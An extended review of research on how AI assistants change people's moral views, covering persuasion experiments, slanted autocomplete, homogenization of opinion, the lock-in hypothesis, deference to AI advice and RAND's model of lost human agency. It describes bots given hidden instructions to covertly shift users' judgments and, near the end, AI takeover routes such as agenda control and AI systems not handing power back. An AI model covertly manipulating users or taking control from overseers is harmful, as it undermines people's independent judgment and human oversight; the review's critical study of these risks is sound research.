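The evidence for the policy results is also weaker than the evidence for changes in moral leaning. The researchers could randomly assign people to bots but not to moral leanings. People with strong rule-based leanings may oppose a policy for some other reason, such as their religion. An effect through one leaning does not establish an overall difference in policy views, because other effects of the conversation could add to it or cancel it.

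### One bot pushing in both directions

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a single persuasive bot to make some moral judgments stricter and others more lenient. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One act was a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

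For four of the acts, the bot had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. It tried to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5, and it chose a direction at random for ratings of exactly 5. For the other four, a control bot chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all eight acts again about two weeks later.

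When the bot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 at the follow-up, although this comparison included only 26 people. Ratings in the control condition barely changed within the session. The persuasive bot had a less consistent effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoer deserved, which it had not been instructed to change.

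Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but their evidence for this is weak because the ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation.

Basing the direction of persuasion on the first rating also makes it harder to tell how much the bot changed people's ratings. Ratings vary a little from day to day, so someone who gives an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one next time even if nobody tries to persuade her (regression to the mean). The bot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high and low ratings tend to move anyway.

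Teng and colleagues tested for regression to the mean by comparing persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of 5. Within the session, only the persuaded ratings changed significantly, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, high control ratings also fell, while the ratings the bot had lowered stayed about the same. The difference between them therefore shrank, and the test does not show how much of it remained.

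The study's overall index of persuasion has a related flaw. For acts that the persuasive bot discussed, the index counts a change in the intended direction, usually towards the middle, as positive. For control acts, it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so movements towards the middle from opposite ends cancel out. Regression to the mean could therefore make the persuasive bot score higher than the control bot even if it persuaded nobody. Choosing the direction at random for every rating would have avoided both problems.

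Participants found the two bots about equally likable and convincing. These ratings cannot establish Teng and colleagues' conclusion that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. A participant could notice that the bot was taking a side and still find it no more convincing than a bot that talked about pets. Asking participants directly whether the bot had tried to change their minds would have provided better evidence.

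### Suggestions while writing

An AI can also influence people who have not asked for its opinion. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with a writing tool that suggested how to continue a sentence. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. The tool offered some of them phrases in favour of such tests, which they could accept by pressing a key.

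Afterwards, these writers' opinions were nearly half a point closer to the tool's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. It was also larger than the shift among people who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which suggests that writing with the tool had an effect beyond the information it supplied.

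The second experiment covered more clearly moral topics, including the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so they could see how far each person moved. Writers again shifted towards the tool's position, while the control group did not. Neither warning people about the bias before they wrote nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift. According to Dolan, most writers denied that the tool had influenced them.

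These results make it harder to find independent respondents. A survey that excludes people who ask chatbots for moral advice would still include people who use an AI to finish their emails. It also doesn't seem enough to tell respondents that a tool is biased and ask them to discount it. However, the experiments measured only short-term effects and used suggestions that the researchers had deliberately slanted.

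### AI against expert persuaders

Much larger experiments on political persuasion show that a conversation can strongly influence people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, an AI or a human tried to win participants' support for a British policy proposal. In the first study, elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two studies, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

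AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. People who read a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

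When people accept some of an AI's answers and reject others, their agreement is good evidence that an answer is right only if they can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at distinguishing true factual claims from false ones. They might be better at judging moral arguments, but people in the trolley experiment followed ChatGPT's advice whichever side it supported.

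In September 2026, the researchers asked participants about the same policies again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 people from the policy studies who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a fourth study, AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

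In Lyu and colleagues' Study 1, about 72% of the shift from the rules bot and 81% of the shift from the outcomes bot remained after two weeks. The topics and measures differ too much to compare this directly with the result on policy views, but both could reflect the same gradual decline. Two weeks is too short to tell a lasting change of principle from an effect that will mostly disappear within a year. If shifts in moral views fade as these shifts in policy views did, a single conversation last year would bias a survey today only slightly.

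### Years with an ordinary assistant

These experiments don't show how an ordinary assistant affects its users' moral views over months or years. In most of them, researchers instructed the AI to persuade people or built it to favour one side. DeliberationBench studies models that nobody has told to persuade. Krügel and colleagues used ChatGPT's own answers, but each participant in their study read only one. An ordinary assistant may present both sides or give different advice on different days, which could weaken its influence. Users may also accept only some of its advice, as Landes, Francis and Everett suggest in the title of their 2026 paper, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

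But an assistant can favour one side without being instructed to persuade. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. It also suggests that a model could absorb its users' moral leanings and reinforce them through its advice. If the change between versions extends to everyday questions, it could steadily push users in one direction without anyone at the company having planned it.

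Frequent use could turn small, temporary effects into a lasting shift. Suppose each conversation moves a user one point towards the assistant's view, and half of any shift wears off every four weeks. If she has one such conversation a week, her total shift will level off at about 6 points. It will be smaller if later conversations repeat arguments she already knows, and larger if each one makes her more receptive to the next. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects of a single one. For moral views, such a study would need to follow people who use an ordinary assistant and a comparison group who don't, and test both groups on dilemmas the users had not discussed with the assistant.

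## How shared AI use makes moral views more alike

People's moral views can grow more alike even if no AI tries to persuade anyone. Suppose a million people ask a few AI assistants about promises they want to get out of. The assistants all weigh what each person stands to gain or lose and offer to draft a tactful apology. Some users keep their promises and others don't, but most come to think about the question in terms of gains and feelings, and fewer mention that they gave their word. Users repeat the assistants' framing to friends and in online posts, and companies train the next assistants on those posts.

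Shared AI use can make moral views more alike only if assistants give similar answers to moral questions and users repeat those answers in what they say and write. Training models on what users publish can then reinforce the effect. There is good evidence that models resemble one another and that AI makes people's writing more alike, but much less evidence that it makes their moral beliefs more alike.

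### How similar the models are

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested five American and five Chinese models on 3,000 situations in which people had asked for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four possible actions, which expressed different values, such as security or tradition. The researchers counted how often each model chose actions expressing each of ten values. The models' profiles were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair. Among 47 Americans who answered the same kind of question, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

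Part of this contrast is statistical, because each model's profile averages thousands of answers while each person's rests on about 110, so chance makes people look more different from one another than they are. Two models can also have the same profile and still choose differently in a particular case. The models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the average human profile, so if everyone adopted a model's priorities, the average might hardly change while the differences between people disappeared.

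*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of ten models with those of commenters on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models' judgments were close to the commenters' when commenters agreed with one another. When commenters were almost evenly split, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. On these dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time.

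The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'. Reddit commenters don't represent the general public, but their comments show how many considerations a user might miss by asking a model instead of a crowd.

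Models differ on some measures. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgments by a few basic concerns such as loyalty, and found that models from different companies weigh these concerns differently. Its sample of questions and answers was small.

### What counts as similar

Many studies measure diversity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score for comparing two lists, cosine similarity, is close to 1 for near-copies and close to 0 for unrelated texts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used such scores to argue that language models repeat themselves and one another.

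Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the Artificial Hivemind paper used the wrong baseline. It compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also passed the paper's convergence threshold of 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but nobody can say how much of it is specific to AI without a matching set of human answers.

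When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The rest contained many rarer comparisons, so the models could produce alternatives but seldom did.

The choice of measure matters even more for moral views. Two essays that reach opposite conclusions about promises may score as similar because they share most of their vocabulary, while essays that agree for unrelated reasons may score as different. To find out whether people still disagree, a researcher has to record each person's position and reasons.

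### Writing and brainstorming with AI

Several experiments have found that people who write with AI produce more similar texts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes some of them. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people were less diverse when written with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike.

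People can resist this pull toward similarity. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches, with or without an AI. The AI's complete drafts were very similar to one another, but participants revised them, and the final texts were much closer in variety to unaided writing, though still less varied on most measures. Rewarding originality instead of quality made AI-assisted writing more diverse, although the effect was statistically significant only for the pitches. Participants with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar texts.

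AI can also change the position a text takes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote about whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on AI than among those who had no access to it. If participants chose how much to rely on it, those without a firm opinion may have relied on it most, which could explain part of the difference. The paper concludes that the AI-written essays failed to convey what users thought. If so, people's published views would become more alike even though their private views still differed. However, the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed that writing with a slanted tool can also change the writer's opinion.

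The best evidence against homogenization comes from Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. They asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tire. Each participant read some examples, then added an idea that later participants in the same chain might see. Some of the examples came from ChatGPT, except in the control group, where they all came from people.

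Ideas in the human-only chains became more alike as the chains went on. When participants saw many AI examples, this convergence disappeared, and their ideas were more diverse overall than those in the human-only chains, though no more creative. Seeing a few AI examples had little or no effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that participants in the human-only chains were converging on one another's ideas, and that ideas from outside the chain interrupted this.

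Whether AI narrows people's views may therefore depend on what it replaces. An assistant might introduce a new consideration about promises to someone whose neighbours all think alike, but a person who used to argue with a varied group of friends might lose several. The experiment also differs from ordinary use of an assistant. Participants saw AI ideas mixed with human ones and never talked to the AI. They were also told to be original, which few people try to be when they decide whether to keep a promise.

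### The loop through published text

An AI's answers can shape its successors through published text as well as through the ratings that train reward models. Suppose 10% of published writing about promises argues that a small gain never justifies breaking one. An assistant trained on this writing favours common answers, so it gives that view only 5% of the time. If the assistant writes half of all new texts about promises, the view's share of those texts falls to 7.5%.

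The view's share then depends on the people who write without AI. If they keep defending the view at the old rate, its share levels off at about 6.7%. If they take their views from whatever they read, its share falls by a quarter with each generation of models and reaches 3.2% after four. A population that keeps forming its own judgments can stop the decline, but can't reverse it while the assistant still under-represents the view.

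Some evidence suggests that AI's wording spreads this way. According to a review by Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, words that ChatGPT uses disproportionately often became abruptly more common in spontaneous human speech within two years of its release. But people can pick up a word without the opinion that came with it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, who found that style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

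### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a feedback loop between people and AI can entrench false beliefs. An AI learns what people believe, repeats it to them with authority, and then learns from their increased confidence. They call the end state "lock-in", where one set of beliefs dominates and persists while the alternatives fade.

In their formal model, a group of users tries to estimate an unknown number, and each user keeps taking noisy measurements of it. At every step, the AI combines all the users' beliefs and reports the result, and each user combines the report with her own measurements. The report already contains her earlier belief, but she treats it as independent evidence, so she counts that belief twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

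Let *n* be the number of users, λ₁ the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a trust of 1 means taking its stated certainty at face value. For each unit of confidence the AI sends out, it gets *n*λ₁λ₂ units back. Everyone's belief converges on the true number if this product is at most 1, but the group is certain to settle on a wrong number if it is above 1.

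With 100 users, the threshold is reached when both kinds of trust equal 0.1. At 0.09, the product is 0.81, and an echo shrinks to 12% of its original strength after ten round trips. At 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the echo grows almost sevenfold over the same number of trips. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so a growing echo soon outweighs them, and the group becomes certain of whatever the earliest measurements suggested.

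"Wrong" here means only that the group never reaches the exact number. In the example with a trust of 0.11, the final belief is about as accurate as an average of more than a thousand independent measurements, so it would usually be very close to the truth. Lock-in does more harm if the AI starts with a confident mistake, because above the threshold part of that mistake stays in the group's belief permanently, while below it new evidence eventually corrects the mistake.

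The model also leaves out forces that work against lock-in. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and abilities that an AI acquires from sources other than people. They add that people tend to trust others less as a group grows, so having many users does not by itself push the product above 1. It is also unclear what would serve as fresh measurements for moral questions. Someone may learn something new by breaking a promise and seeing how badly her neighbour takes it, but perhaps not by only discussing promises with the assistant.

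### Simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. They used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with differing views on a contested question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority on the subject, which read everyone's views in each round and announced a combined view. The simulated people then updated their own views according to how much they had been told to trust the authority.

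On all four questions tested, the views became less diverse and ended near one extreme. For example, opinions on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two opposing camps, but after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes a simulation in which opinions moved the other way. An AI instructed to be neutral pulled a group's views from the extremes towards the middle. Language models played the people in this simulation too. Models may be more willing than people to revise a view when an authority speaks, and copies of one model may drift in the same direction because they share its leanings. The two simulations show how convergence could happen, but we can't tell from either how fast real people converge or on which view.

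### Evidence from chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and older versions of ChatGPT. They used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

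They then calculated what they call lineage diversity. For every pair of concepts in users' messages, they found the smallest branch that contains both. "Promise" and "contract" might share a small branch, while "promise" and "vaccination" might meet only near the root. If the tree has *T* concepts and *R* is the average, over all pairs, of *T* divided by the size of the shared branch, then

*D* = 1 − log(*R*) / log(*T*)

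The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 1,000.

The score is very sensitive to repetition. If 0.1% of the pairs in that tree are identical and the rest are unrelated, the score is again 0.5. If 1% are identical, it falls to 0.33. A large drop can therefore come from a few topics becoming more popular. Qiu and colleagues removed many messages that looked like automated requests and repeated the analysis with other measures, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

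Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Stronger evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the slope of the diversity trend changed suddenly at these dates, and found that it turned downward after all three switches they could study. Results on the other measures were broadly consistent with this for two of the switches but gave little support for the third.

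To rule out a change in who used the site as the cause, they also followed its most active 1% of users. Diversity declined on all six measures after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline on the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

Even a lasting drop in the diversity of messages doesn't necessarily mean that beliefs have converged, because messages record what people want help with. A student who asks about euthanasia for an essay may have no opinion on it, and her next request may be about something else because the essay is finished. Lineage diversity also doesn't measure which side people take. If half of all users defended strict promise-keeping last year and nobody does now, the score stays the same as long as users mention promises as often as before.

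Product changes could also explain the drops. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so the same people bring it more of those tasks and fewer others. Following individual users doesn't rule this out. Qiu and colleagues are not certain why the drops occurred and consider their evidence preliminary. They suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. If the researchers also asked those users about their moral views, they could test directly whether the altered answers changed those views.

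### Convergence for good reasons

People can also converge because they have heard better arguments. Opposition to slavery was once a minority view and is now almost universal, and few people would want that disagreement to return. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, questions experts and discusses policies in small groups. Participants' opinions often move closer together after they have heard the other side.

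*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared four such polls with conversations between 4,088 Americans and six leading AI models about the same 65 proposals. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as they had in the polls, which suggests that the models supplied some of the same good reasons. But Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar results can come from different processes.

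However, a single AI conversation of about ten minutes showed no sign of making political views more alike. The standard deviation of opinion rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not significantly more than in a control group that chatted about travel. In the deliberative polls, it fell by 0.13. But Hewitt and colleagues also found no significant overall difference in how the six models changed people's views, so using different companies' assistants may not keep those views apart.

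### How the check loses its dissenters

Homogenization threatens human judgment as a check on AI values even when most people already agree with the AI. Suppose 8% of people would reject the assistant's advice about promises because a promise gives the person it was made to a claim that small gains can't override. In a survey of 1,000 people, 80 would object, and a researcher who read their reasons could notice that the assistant never mentions such a claim. If homogenization cuts the objectors to 0.5%, only five remain, and the researcher could easily mistake them for people who misread the question. The survey would then lose the answers most likely to expose the assistant's mistake, even though agreement with the assistant rose only from 92% to 99.5%.

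People can lose a moral idea while still disagreeing about what to do. Suppose AI users no longer think that a promise gives the person it was made to a claim on them. Some may still keep their promises because breaking them would hurt someone's feelings, and others may break them because the gain is large enough. A survey that records only their verdicts would find a healthy split and would not detect that the idea had disappeared.

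A researcher can ask people for the best argument against their own view to see whether they have answered an objection or no longer think of it. People who changed their minds after a real debate should be able to describe the neighbour's claim and say why they think it fails, while people who simply absorbed the assistant's framing may not think of it.

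## Dependence on AI for moral judgment

If people rely on an assistant to form their moral judgments, it can weaken the human check without arguing for anything. Suppose the man who promised his neighbour a lift asks the assistant what to do before he has thought about it himself. He never forms an unaided opinion, so a researcher who surveys him later has no independent judgment to compare with the assistant's answer.

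Someone who consults an AI assistant on a moral question might already have a view and drop it because the assistant disagrees, without considering why. This is deference, and it makes his answer a copy of the assistant's. After years of such help, he may also be worse at judging alone. A survey that bars him from using the assistant would then record a judgment that is his own but less reliable than it used to be.

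Deference to AI and loss of skill in moral judgment can occur separately. Someone who always asks an AI first may still weigh its advice carefully, and someone who defers on a few hard questions may get plenty of practice on the rest. The two problems also need different remedies, since recording people's answers before they see the AI's prevents deference during a survey but cannot restore a lost skill.

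### Asking before thinking

Advice influences what people think about as well as what they decide. In *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, Requarth (2026) argues that spotting a bad suggestion is a different ability from noticing that one's sense of the problem has changed. The man may reject the assistant's advice about his promise and still think about the question in the assistant's terms.

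Requarth describes an experiment in which manipulated asking prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as they influenced students, although the agents largely denied it. The experiment didn't involve moral judgment or AI, but it suggests that experience doesn't protect people from being influenced by a starting point someone else supplied.

It is unclear how often people bring moral questions to chatbots. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. Participants rated how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Those who prayed and attended services more often also sought this advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked.

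The main explanation seems to be that religious people seek more moral advice in general. Participants who consulted many sources that were neither religious nor AI also consulted chatbots more, and this tendency accounted for most of the link between religion and chatbot use. Zheng and colleagues conclude that chatbots supplement people's other advisers rather than replace them. That makes dependence less likely, as long as the other advisers haven't taken their views from the same assistant. Given this result, researchers also can't assume that devout people have had little exposure to AI advice.

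These surveys show who asks more often, but they don't measure how many moral questions chatbots answer. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) cite a study of how people use ChatGPT and think people are relatively unlikely to approach chatbots for moral advice. But Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026, and if one user in a hundred asked a moral question each week, that would still be 9 million people. Counting explicit requests would also miss some moral advice. For example, a user may ask for help writing a tactful message to get out of a promise without asking whether he should break it.

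The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarizes four studies with more than 2,600 participants, who said they trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. Landes and colleagues tested whether this distrust stops people from following AI advice.

### Do people follow the reasons or the recommendation?

A person defers when she changes her mind because of who or what gave the advice, rather than because she has considered the reasons for it and finds them good. Landes and colleagues looked for deference by checking whether advice has more influence when people think well of the adviser, and whether a recommendation has just as much influence without reasons.

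In Study 1, 189 people in the UK considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man agrees to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. For each dilemma, participants read four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. For the laptop, the selfish advice called the higher price a fair market opportunity and said the uncle would understand, while the altruistic advice praised trust and integrity.

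Some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the supposed author made no significant difference to how much the advice influenced them.

In Study 2, 490 people judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and buying at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants then saw their dilemma again with advice from Study 1, which they believed AdviceAI had just written.

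Selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether participants had used the good chatbot or the bad one. Altruistic advice moved answers the other way, but by less. Participants had noticed the difference in quality, initially rating the good chatbot's advice at 38 and the bad one's at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. After the bad chatbot gave one sensible answer, its rating rose to about 1.

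This result fits two explanations. Participants may have found the reasons convincing, which would be sensible even if the chatbot had talked nonsense earlier. Or they may have deferred to any answer that looked competent. Study 3 separated these explanations by changing the reasons. Its 663 participants all used the good chatbot and received selfish advice, which came in three versions:

- the original advice with its reasons;
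- a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to make it equally long;
- a recommendation with absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price.

The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points for the original advice, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the comparison does not show that good reasons made the advice more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer "but not blindly", accepting a recommendation if it seems good enough and rejecting it if they notice something badly wrong.

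The evidence for deference is good but not conclusive. The bare recommendation told participants to "sell the laptop for more money", which named the main selfish reason without arguing for it. Participants could have supplied the rest of the reasoning themselves. A dilemma in which the reasons are harder to guess would be a better test. Nobody in Study 3 answered twice without advice, so it is unclear how much of the 7-point shift came from the bare recommendation and how much from reconsidering. Landes and colleagues also did not measure how long the changes lasted.

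Participants' accounts are a poor guide to what influenced them. Those who saw the original advice were more likely to say that its reasons had made them rethink than those who saw only the recommendation, but their answers did not change significantly more. Researchers therefore can't reliably tell deference from reflection by asking users whether the assistant's reasons convinced them.

Rejecting advice that comes with absurd reasons improves the human check only slightly, because an AI with a mistaken value framework will rarely give reasons as absurd as the claims about sentient laptops. Its reasons will usually be fluent and partly sensible, like those for breaking the promise to the uncle. In the copying model, a person who copies half the time catches 35% of the AI's mistakes. If one mistake in ten came with absurd reasons and she never copied those, she would catch about 39%.

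### Following a biased hiring recommendation

People can follow an AI's recommendations very closely even when they show no overall preference of their own. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two belonged to one other racial group, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. Each valid choice had to include more candidates from one of the two racial groups than from the other.

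Without AI advice, participants chose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs 49.3% of the time. When the AI recommended only white candidates, they did so 90.4% of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates, they chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time. Participants also followed milder bias, favouring white candidates 75% of the time when the AI favoured them about 74% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor did not fully resist them.

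In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) treat these results as evidence that AI threatens people's ability to make their own decisions. They assume participants drew on their own beliefs and values when choosing without AI. But an average near 50% could also come from people choosing almost at random between equally good candidates, or from opposite preferences that cancelled out.

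The results are strong evidence that people followed the advice, but not evidence that it changed their values. A recommendation is an easy way to choose between equally qualified candidates, and participants may have thought the AI had noticed something about quality that they had missed. Someone could follow the advice and still believe that race should play no part in hiring. Because the round without AI always came first, the researchers would have needed another unaided round afterwards, preferably some weeks later, to find out whether the bias lasted.

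The experiment still matters for using human moral judgment to check AI values, because a survey that shows people the AI's answer can mistake following the AI's advice for people's own moral judgment.

### Losing practice

People may also lose some of their ability to judge moral questions on their own. Philosophers call this moral deskilling, and Landes and colleagues cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor on it. On this view, moral judgment is a skill that people develop and maintain through practice. Someone deciding whether to keep a promise has to notice who would be affected, weigh conflicting considerations, and live with the result. If an assistant does the weighing for her, she gets less practice and may eventually do it worse.

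Such a loss would weaken disagreement as evidence that the AI is wrong, which copying alone does not do. In the copying model, disagreement is equally strong evidence however common copying is, provided that people who judge alone stay as accurate as before. If their accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, one person's disagreement would lower the probability that the AI is right from 0.80 to 0.73 instead of 0.63. The majority would also begin to endorse the AI's mistakes when 17% of people copied it, rather than 29%.

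One reply is that advice can train judgment. People have always learned about morality from friends, books and sermons, and Landes and colleagues argue that weighing an adviser's reasons helps people develop their own moral understanding. They also mention proposals for a Socratic assistant, which would discuss moral questions with users. If it asked the man what his neighbour was counting on but never told him what to do, he would have no recommendation to defer to.

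Which side is right depends largely on how people use the advice. The assistant gives them practice if they examine its reasons, but very little if they only check that the answer seems good enough, as participants in Study 3 appear to have done. Better practice would not guarantee independence, because a user can learn to reason well about the considerations an assistant raises and still miss the ones it overlooks.

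To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to take the AI away and compare people's unaided performance with their earlier performance, or with that of people who never had help. Most such tests concern reasoning or professional skills, where researchers can mark the answers. A drop in performance while people are using AI does not show that they have lost a skill. Requarth describes a study in which the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used automated detection. This shows that help can make experts perform worse while they use it, but not that they remain worse without it.

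Results about mathematics or diagnosis might not apply to moral judgment. People who stop doing algebra may go months without practice, but they face small moral choices every day, mostly with no assistant involved. They also have to notice that a choice is a moral one before they can ask for advice. On the other hand, someone whose moral judgment has declined may get no clear sign of it, whereas a student who has lost practice at algebra will find out in the next exam.

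Moral skill is also hard to measure. Lyu and colleagues tested people without a bot two weeks after their discussions, but they measured whether people leaned towards rules or outcomes, not how well they judged. A test could measure skill without assuming which verdicts are right by checking whether people treat similar cases alike, how many relevant considerations they raise unprompted, and whether they can state the best objection to their own view. Researchers would need to give these tests before and after several months of ordinary AI use, and compare the results with those of a group that didn't use AI.

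### RAND's model of lost agency

Groups, as well as individuals, can become dependent on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, approaches this problem through social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

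The model concerns who belongs to a group's decisive coalitions, the sets of members who can settle a decision if they agree. On a five-member hospital ethics committee that decides by majority, any three members form such a coalition. In an interview published as RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes three ways people could lose control, and the committee can illustrate each.

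- **Disenfranchisement:** the hospital automates routine cases, so no human coalition decides them.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems get seats on the committee. If they hold two of the five, the humans can still decide without them, but only if all three agree. If they hold three, they can decide without any human.
- **Agenda control:** people keep all five seats, but an AI chooses the options they see. They can't vote for an option they never hear about.

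Of these, agenda control is the most similar to asking an AI assistant about a question before thinking it through oneself. A committee could vote freely on every case and still never consider an option that the AI left out.

The approach assumes that a group's agency depends on who can settle its decisions, and that AI systems can count as members. It models how people could lose control and doesn't measure how much they have already lost. Counting how many members are human would also miss deference. On a committee of five humans, for example, an AI's recommendation always wins if three of them always accept it.

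Boudreaux suggests warning signs that could reveal this, including how often people override an AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Override rates are hard to interpret because they fall when more people copy the AI, but also when the AI improves or the cases become easier.

Boudreaux warns that people might be unable to regain control from AI. The AI systems might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux therefore advise organisations to check whether they could return to human decision-making, which means keeping the expertise and institutional knowledge to do so. An ethics committee, for example, would need members who still regularly decide difficult cases without AI.

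## Populations kept apart from AI

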